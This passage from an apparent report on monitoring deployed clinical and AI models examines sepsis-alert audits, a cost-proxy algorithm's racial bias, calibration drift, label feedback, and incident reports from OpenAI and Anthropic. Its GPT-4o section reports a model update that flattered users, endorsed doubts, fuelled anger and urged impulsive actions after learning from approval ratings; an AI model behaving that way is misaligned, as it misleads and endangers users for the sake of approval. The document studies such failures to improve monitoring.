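*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to the second version's scores from 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. The PPV was 14.5% per patient, or about six false alerts for every true one, and 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital willing to accept ten false alerts for each true one would therefore approve the model if it used the per-patient results but reject it if it used the per-prediction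 results.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-patient method is biased in the model's favour. Their version of the method takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, ignoring any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it takes the highest score of the whole stay, but those stays are usually short (a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis), so there is less time for a false alarm.

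The size of the gap depends on how the model was set up and scored. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, and their AUROCs for sepsis in the next 12 hours were 0.75 to 0.85, well above 0.62. Unlike the Boston hospitals, theirs had adjusted the model to local patients. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour since admission and averaged them, so the model couldn't score higher just by predicting more risk early in a stay, when sepsis is more common.

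Whether an audit should count patients or individual predictions depends on what the hospital does with an alert. Counting patients makes sense if a flagged patient goes on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, but if each alert calls a nurse to the bedside, the nurse's workload depends on the individual predictions. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, staff who responded to every alert from the first version of Epic's model would have evaluated 109 patients for each one who developed sepsis within four hours, compared with between 24 and 69 for the second version.

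Many hospitals mute alerts for a while after one fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later correct ones. The Boston study covers only eleven weeks, so it can't show whether any of these error rates were stable.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The sepsis audits compared the model's predictions with a better version of the label it was meant to predict. A model can also predict its label well even though the label is a poor *proxy*, or stand-in, for what its users care about.

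US health systems use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered the rest of the top 45%.

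Costs are easy to measure, and sicker patients usually cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they had less access to care, they trusted it less, and doctors treated them differently. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same costs. Suppose each illness adds $3,000 to a patient's yearly costs, and Black patients cost $1,800 less at any level of illness. A White patient with four illnesses then costs $12,000, and a Black patient with the same costs and the same score has 4.6 illnesses.

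Obermeyer and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data:

| Compared at the same score | Black patients | White patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year's costs, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 | 3% |
| Next year's costs, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 | 4% |
| Chronic illnesses, at the cut-off for automatic entry | 4.8 | 3.8 | 26% |

A monitor that used costs as its label would produce only the first two rows, and would report every year that the predictions matched the outcomes for both groups. An externally set tolerance wouldn't help, since a 10% limit on the gap in costs would never trigger an alarm. A random audit sample wouldn't help either, because it would measure the error in predicted costs more precisely but not the error in who gets care. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) likewise concludes that a conventional validity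 check would have cleared the algorithm.

The audit succeeded because the researchers linked the scores to diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. In symbols, for a risk score $R$, the cost check compares the average cost $C$ of Black and White patients with the same score, and the audit compares their average health $H$:

$$E[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx E[C \mid R, \text{White}], \qquad E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] \neq E[H \mid R, \text{White}]$$

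To estimate the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%, an ideal that no available algorithm had reached. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group under a model that predicted costs and 26.7% under one that predicted chronic illnesses.

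The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the bias, as Chicago Booth Review reports. A new version that predicted a combination of cost and health reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure.

Obermeyer and colleagues had data from 2013 to 2015, but their main comparisons combine the three years and so don't show whether the gap was the same in each. The gap was likely a lasting one, because researchers had known about its cause, the difference in spending, for at least two decades. The manufacturer's larger dataset shows that the problem went beyond one hospital, but not whether it stayed constant.

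The health measures are also proxies, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have an illness that was never recorded. If Black patients had less access to care, the true difference in health may be larger than 26%.

### Four systems that did change

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four had met their acceptance criteria before launch, and nobody altered the models or their thresholds during that period.

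Kopanitsa measured calibration with two numbers from a curve that relates the predicted risk $\hat p$ to the actual risk $p$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept $a$ of 0 and a slope $b$ of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a negative intercept generally means they are too high.

| System | AUROC before launch | First six months | Later | Slope before launch | First six months | Later |
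|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, patients getting worse | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B, sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C, diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D, risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In systems A and B, the AUROC hardly changed in the first six months, while the calibration slope was already well below 1. This is possible because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a model's predictions for four patients are 80%, 40%, 20% and 10%, halving all of them leaves the AUROC unchanged. The AUROC later fell noticeably in every system except C.

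The changes were large enough to affect care. System A's later intercept was −0.36. If this intercept and the slope of 0.71 come from the same fitted curve, a predicted risk of 90% corresponded to an actual risk of about 77%, and a predicted risk of 50% to about 41%. A ward that acted on every prediction above 50% would have responded to many patients whose actual risk was below 50%.

An alert that looks for change could have caught this error if its baseline had stayed fixed at pre-launch values. Missing inputs and data delays also tended to increase before or alongside the loss of calibration, and the hospital could measure both without waiting for labels, which took up to eight weeks for system C. These signals help detect errors that grow, but they would not have helped with the cost algorithm, whose data could arrive complete and on time while its label was wrong.

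Kopanitsa compares each system with its own results before launch, so the study can't reveal an error that was there from the beginning. Kopanitsa argues that fragility after launch can be a structural property of clinical AI, but a study of four systems at one organisation can't show how common it is. The links with missing data are correlations, so they don't prove that missing data caused the decline.

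### Labels that the system distorts

All these audits relied on hospital records, and a system in use can affect what goes into those records. The simplest case is a hospital that checks only the patients its model flags. Suppose a model screens 10,000 patients for a disease that 500 of them have. It flags 400 patients, of whom 250 have the disease, and doctors test only those 400:

| | What is true | What the record shows |
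|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 500 | 250 |
| Flagged by the model | 250 | 250 |
| Missed by the model | 250 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 100% |
| PPV | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The 250 misses never enter the record, so the recorded sensitivity is 100% every month. It would still be 100% if the model got worse and flagged only 150 of the 500. Recorded cases would then fall from 250 to 150, and the hospital could easily conclude that the disease had become less common. If the hospital retrained the model on its own records, the missed patients would count as healthy examples.

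In practice, doctors find some of the cases a model misses. If the model caught 250 cases and missed another 250, and doctors found 50 of the missed ones, the recorded sensitivity would be 250 out of 300, or 83%, still far above the true 50%.

The sepsis audits have a milder form of this problem. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study counts a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered both antibiotics and a culture, which tests body fluid for infection. A patient whose sepsis was missed by both the doctors and the model therefore counts as not having it. Alerts can also create sepsis labels by prompting doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Suppose 1,000 alerts include 130 patients with sepsis, and the alerts lead doctors to order both for another 50 patients whose organs are failing for some other reason. The recorded PPV rises from 13% to 18%, although the model has not improved.

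Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis was about as common after the switch to the second version as before. That is only partly reassuring, since the first version had already been sending alerts at all four systems and could have influenced the earlier labels too. The overall rate could also have stayed the same if doctors ordered more cultures for flagged patients and fewer for the rest. Only the second version's alerts reached doctors during the study, so any such effect would have made that version look better than it was compared with the first.

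The Boston study avoids this part of the problem because doctors never saw the model's scores. The model's per-patient PPV there was 14.5%, near the low end of the range at the other four systems. This is consistent with a small distortion in the other study, but the hospitals, thresholds and model versions also differed. The Boston study's labels still leave out patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

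When staff follow a system's predictions, their decisions can also hide a wrong proxy. In the care programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Picking the same number of patients from each band of scores at random would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking those with the most predicted illnesses in each band would have given 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected little of the bias, and an auditor who treated their choices as the right answers would have missed most of it.

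An effective alert can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would need intensive care without early treatment. If treatment keeps 30 of them out of intensive care, the record shows 30 correct alerts and 70 false ones. Kopanitsa notes this kind of feedback but doesn't model it. The feedback could explain some of system A's apparent overestimates, since that system predicts transfers to intensive care and ward teams act on its scores. But the share of patients transferred stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, which suggests prevention wasn't the main cause.

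Running a model silently before launch prevents its alerts from affecting the labels, but silencing it after launch isn't always possible. Wong and colleagues couldn't silence both versions because the hospitals depended on the alerts. A hospital can instead check some of the patients its model didn't flag. In the screening example, testing a random 600 of the 9,600 unflagged patients would find about 16 with the disease. That implies about 250 missed cases, give or take 120, while the hospital's record shows none. For sepsis, doctors would have to review the patients' charts, because the usual label already depends on whether somebody suspected an infection.

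## Incident reports and surveys of monitoring practice

AI developers sometimes publish reports on faults that their own checks missed. Three such reports, one from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, cover seven faults. Each fault began at a known time and lasted between a few days and about six weeks, so none was a constant error in the full sense. But some stayed fairly steady while they lasted, and the reports describe what the developers were measuring at the time.

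### A flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

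OpenAI had run four kinds of check before the launch. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, while safety tests mostly covered ways a malicious user could do harm. Experts tried the model by hand. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users, and looked at ratings, preferences and usage. The automated test results generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new model. Some experts said it "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI launched the update because of the good results from users.

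The A/B test was a poor way to catch this fault. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also used ratings of this kind as one of its measures. A model that learns to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, much as the hospital algorithm that predicted costs did well when it was judged on costs.

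OpenAI says it will now block a launch over behaviour problems even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It is also adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and giving more weight to testing by hand. The new tests could catch a constant error if OpenAI sets a limit on how sycophantic any model may be, but if it only compares each update with the previous version, a long-standing level of sycophancy would pass.

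### Three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three bugs made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the bugs to the systems that run the models, not the models themselves.

The routing bug began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. A separate bug, which began on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or caused obvious syntax errors in code. At about the same time, a change to the software that picks each next word exposed a fault that could drop the most likely word from consideration. Whether this fault occurred depended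 on unrelated conditions, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It started investigating late in the month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read.

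The first 24 days of the routing bug are the most relevant here, because the share of affected requests was apparently low and fairly steady. Suppose a model normally gets 10% of test questions wrong, and the bug spoils half of the answers it affects. If the bug affects 0.8% of requests, the error rate rises by 0.4 percentage points. Anthropic would need about 90,000 questions from before the bug began and as many from after to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the 5% significance level. If the bug affects 16% of requests, the error rate rises by eight points, and about 290 questions from each period would be enough. If the test questions only reached healthy servers, no number of questions would reveal the bug. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, which should catch errors of this kind.

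The bug also affected users unevenly, which the overall share did not show. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server, and for the worst-hit users the bug was more like a constant error. Few teams would think to chart these users as a group, because they shared a server rather than a topic or a type of customer.

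### Three changes to Claude Code

Another wave of complaints followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes it to three changes in the products built around the models:

- **Less reasoning.** On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long pauses could make the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
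- **Lost reasoning.** On 26 March it released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- **Word limits.** On 16 April it told the models to write at most 25 words between uses of a tool and, for most tasks, at most 100 in a final answer. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

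Anthropic's tests had shown that medium reasoning effort slightly lowered the model's intelligence and made waits much shorter. Anthropic thought the trade was worthwhile, but many users didn't. A more sensitive test couldn't have settled this, because they disagreed about how much loss of intelligence was acceptable.

The lost-reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's own staff, who were using the product. It arose only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. (When Anthropic later repeated the code review with all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.)

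The word limits come closest to a constant error. Anthropic introduced them on the day it launched Opus 4.7, so anyone monitoring that model in Claude Code had no earlier period to compare with. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no drop in performance. Anthropic found the drop by *ablation*, which here meant removing lines from the instructions and rerunning a broader set of tests. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

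An ablation compares a system with a copy that lacks one part, so it works as well on a fault present since the first day as on a new one. But it finds only losses caused by a part that someone thinks to remove. If a model makes the same mistake with and without an instruction, removing the instruction won't reveal the mistake.

A 3% drop is also easy to miss. If 3% means three percentage points, and a model normally passes 70% of its tasks, two separate runs of 500 tasks will typically differ by about that much by chance. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the noise. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions, continue doing ablations, and have more of its staff use the exact version customers get.

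### How far these faults resemble constant errors

| Fault | Duration | Pattern while it lasted | Main reason the checks missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o | About 5 days | Probably steady | No launch test measured sycophancy |
| Routing bug | About 20 to 42 days, depending on the platform | Steady at first, then much worse | Rare at first, and the tests were noisy |
| Stray characters | Up to 8 days | Intermittent | No launch test looked for them |
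| Dropped words | About 9 to 17 days | Intermittent | The same prompt could work or fail |
| Less reasoning | 34 days | Probably steady | Tests showed a small loss, which Anthropic accepted |
| Lost reasoning | 15 days | Only in sessions that had been idle | Unusual conditions, partly hidden by experiments |
| Word limits | 4 days | Probably steady | The set of tests was too narrow |

The "probably steady" entries are inferences from the faults' causes, since neither company published daily error rates. Most of these faults are evidence that some qualities weren't measured and some tests weren't sensitive enough. An ordinary alert for changes in the right measurement could have caught several of them. For example, a count of Thai characters in answers to English questions should have jumped on 25 August.

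The steadier faults could also have become part of the monitoring baseline within days. For example, a team that started monitoring Claude Code on 10 March 2026 would have treated medium effort as normal.

User feedback helped reveal the problems in all three reports, but complaints, like volatility-based alerts, can miss errors that stay constant. In 2025 Anthropic acted when complaints rose, and in both years it had trouble distinguishing the early complaints from the usual ones. Some people probably complained because they remembered better answers. If Claude Code had used medium effort since its launch, they would have had no better answers to remember and might have complained no more than usual.

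Incident reports are a biased sample because a company can write only about faults that somebody noticed, and people are less likely to notice a fault that has always been there. The shortage of published incidents involving constant errors is therefore weak evidence that such errors are rare.

### What published monitoring methods look for

Two literature reviews by Naveed and colleagues cover monitoring more broadly. The 2025 review covers 100 academic studies and 36 items of "grey literature", such as preprints, blogs and product pages. The 2026 review covers 37 academic sources and 57 grey ones, 39 of them websites for monitoring tools. Both mostly reflect what researchers propose and what vendors sell, which may differ from what teams use. Neither surveys a representative sample of companies.

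Performance decay, which is a change, was the problem most often cited as a reason for monitoring in the sources covered by the 2025 review. Input drift made up 26% of the things monitored in the grey literature and 18% in the academic studies. But checking correctness was also common. The review's tables list 28 studies that measure accuracy against labels, compared with 19 that use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for input drift. These counts don't separate teams that compare accuracy only with an earlier value, such as last month's, from teams that compare it with a fixed limit.

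The techniques covered most in the 2026 review included setting thresholds, collecting data, sending alerts and displaying dashboards. To detect problems, the sources mainly used threshold checks, distances between distributions, fixed rules and automated judges. They gave less attention to looking for problems in particular slices of the data. Fifteen of the 94 sources reported trouble with alert quality or with setting thresholds, and nine reported a lack of accepted standards for monitoring.

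Leest and colleagues write that engineers often choose monitoring rules using their own judgment and may record their decisions only in chat messages or personal notes. One example is a rule that alerts when the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%. It could expose a broken data feed, but it would never detect that a model had always treated premium customers wrongly.

The 2026 review also draws on practitioners' accounts, including eight interview studies with 126 participants and seven surveys with 720. Across all its sources, the most common difficulties were finding which component caused a fault (31 sources) and gaps in skills and responsibility (30). Naveed and colleagues sort the difficulties into 19 categories, none of which is specifically about errors present from the start.

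There is little evidence that the tools work in practice. Nine sources evaluated monitoring in live production, 24 tested an approach or tool only offline or in controlled conditions, and 45 gave no formal evaluation. Of the 50 sources that covered generative AI, 33 were tool websites. One vendor says it has monitored over 10 billion predictions, which shows that its product can handle heavy traffic but not that its alerts are correct.

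Naveed and colleagues recommend using expert review or labels that arrive later to check some cases that a monitor flagged and some that it didn't. If the unflagged cases are a random sample, this audit can also reveal a constant error.

### A trial on chest X-rays

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated monitoring without labels for two commercial systems that read chest X-rays, using 898 old films from one UK National Health Service (NHS) trust and 564 from another. Two of the twelve researchers, including the first author, list an affiliation with Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

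The platform estimated from a set of baseline cases how often each system should report each finding, given the patient's age and sex. A CUSUM then looked for signs that the odds of reporting it had doubled or halved. At the trust with usable data, most findings were stable and four gave a signal, some of which may have been due to chance because the researchers ran many tests. (The platform had deleted the other trust's raw data after 30 days.)

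"Stable" here means that the systems kept reporting a finding about as often as before. The researchers weren't trying to measure diagnostic accuracy, so a system that had always missed half of all lung tumours could also have looked stable.

They also had eight readers accept or reject the AI's output on 180 films each, over ten sessions. At one trust, the readers accepted about 72% of outputs at the start, and this didn't rise over time. At the other, acceptance rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, as estimated by the fitted model. The researchers acknowledge they can't tell whether these readers were learning to trust good outputs or to overlook bad ones.

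The level of agreement matters more than the trend for a constant error. The control chart at the second trust treated 70% agreement as normal, so a reader who rejected 30% of outputs in every session would have looked stable. Some rejections probably reflected minor disagreements, because readers had to reject the whole output if they disagreed with any finding. To estimate the error rate, the trust would have needed experts to check both rejected and accepted outputs.

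### Who monitors AI in hospitals

Even a good monitor needs someone to run it. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 experts, 19 of them in the United States. Ten worked in clinical informatics, five in law or ethics, three as clinicians and three as computer scientists. All did some academic research, and Owens and colleagues recruited them through personal contacts, academic websites and referrals. The results therefore probably reflect large teaching hospitals better than small community ones, where monitoring may well be worse.

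Nearly all participants discussed drift or other problems with models, but none described a well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining them. A chief medical informatics officer recalled that their hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier, then began checking once a year. Another participant's team calculated drift, set thresholds and tried retraining when a model crossed them.

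A physician at another large health system described a simpler practice that is better suited to detecting constant errors. Some time after introducing a tool, staff check whether its overall performance matches the published figures. Those figures come from outside the hospital, so the check can reveal that a model has performed worse there since its first day, as Epic's sepsis model did in Michigan. It can't show whether the published performance was good enough.

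One computer scientist recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months at an institution where they had worked. Nobody noticed until a researcher said the data made no sense. The system wasn't AI, and this is one person's account, but it shows how long wrong outputs can continue when the only check is somebody happening to look.

The participants disagreed about who should monitor the tools. A machine learning researcher didn't think it was a researcher's job and believed that hospital IT departments were too busy with old software. Several others doubted that doctors had the time or expertise. One informaticist explained how nurses could miss a consistent failure in a tool they use. If the tool works badly for a small group of patients, one nurse may see a single case and another may see one months later. Each may take it for a one-off, and the pattern won't be visible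 until somebody puts the cases together.

Owens and colleagues suggest that some institutions benefit from not knowing about harms, because they may then escape liability for them. This is plausible and fits the participants' accounts of pressure to adopt AI quickly, but the interviews can't show how often ignorance is deliberate.

### What official documents ask for

The European Union's AI Act holds high-risk systems to a standard that doesn't depend on their past performance. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies with the Act. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance, and the provider must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. In principle, these requirements cover a system that has been too inaccurate since its first day.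 But the Act gives no general figure for appropriate accuracy, so if a provider declares 88% and the system achieves it every month, somebody still has to decide whether 88% is enough.

In the United States, NIST held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed the literature on monitoring AI after deployment. Airia's *NIST AI 800-4* (2026), a summary by a software vendor, reports that the workshops involved over 200 experts and the review covered 87 papers. The resulting report, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), proposes categories of monitoring and lists gaps, barriers and open questions. It doesn't impose a tolerance or a baseline. Practitioners quoted in it repeatedly ask for guidance on methods.

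The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI models that count as medical devices, but Owens and colleagues note that it has limited jurisdiction over much of the AI that hospitals use. One of their participants proposed copying the federal rules for hospital laboratories. Under those rules, a laboratory must validate a test locally even if the FDA has approved it, appoint a director who is responsible for the work, and undergo inspections.

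A similar rule for AI would establish who is responsible, and local validation could expose an error before a hospital relies on a model. The hospital would still need a target from outside its own records, because an organisation that sets its own target can miss a bias, as the laboratory in the gentamicin case did.
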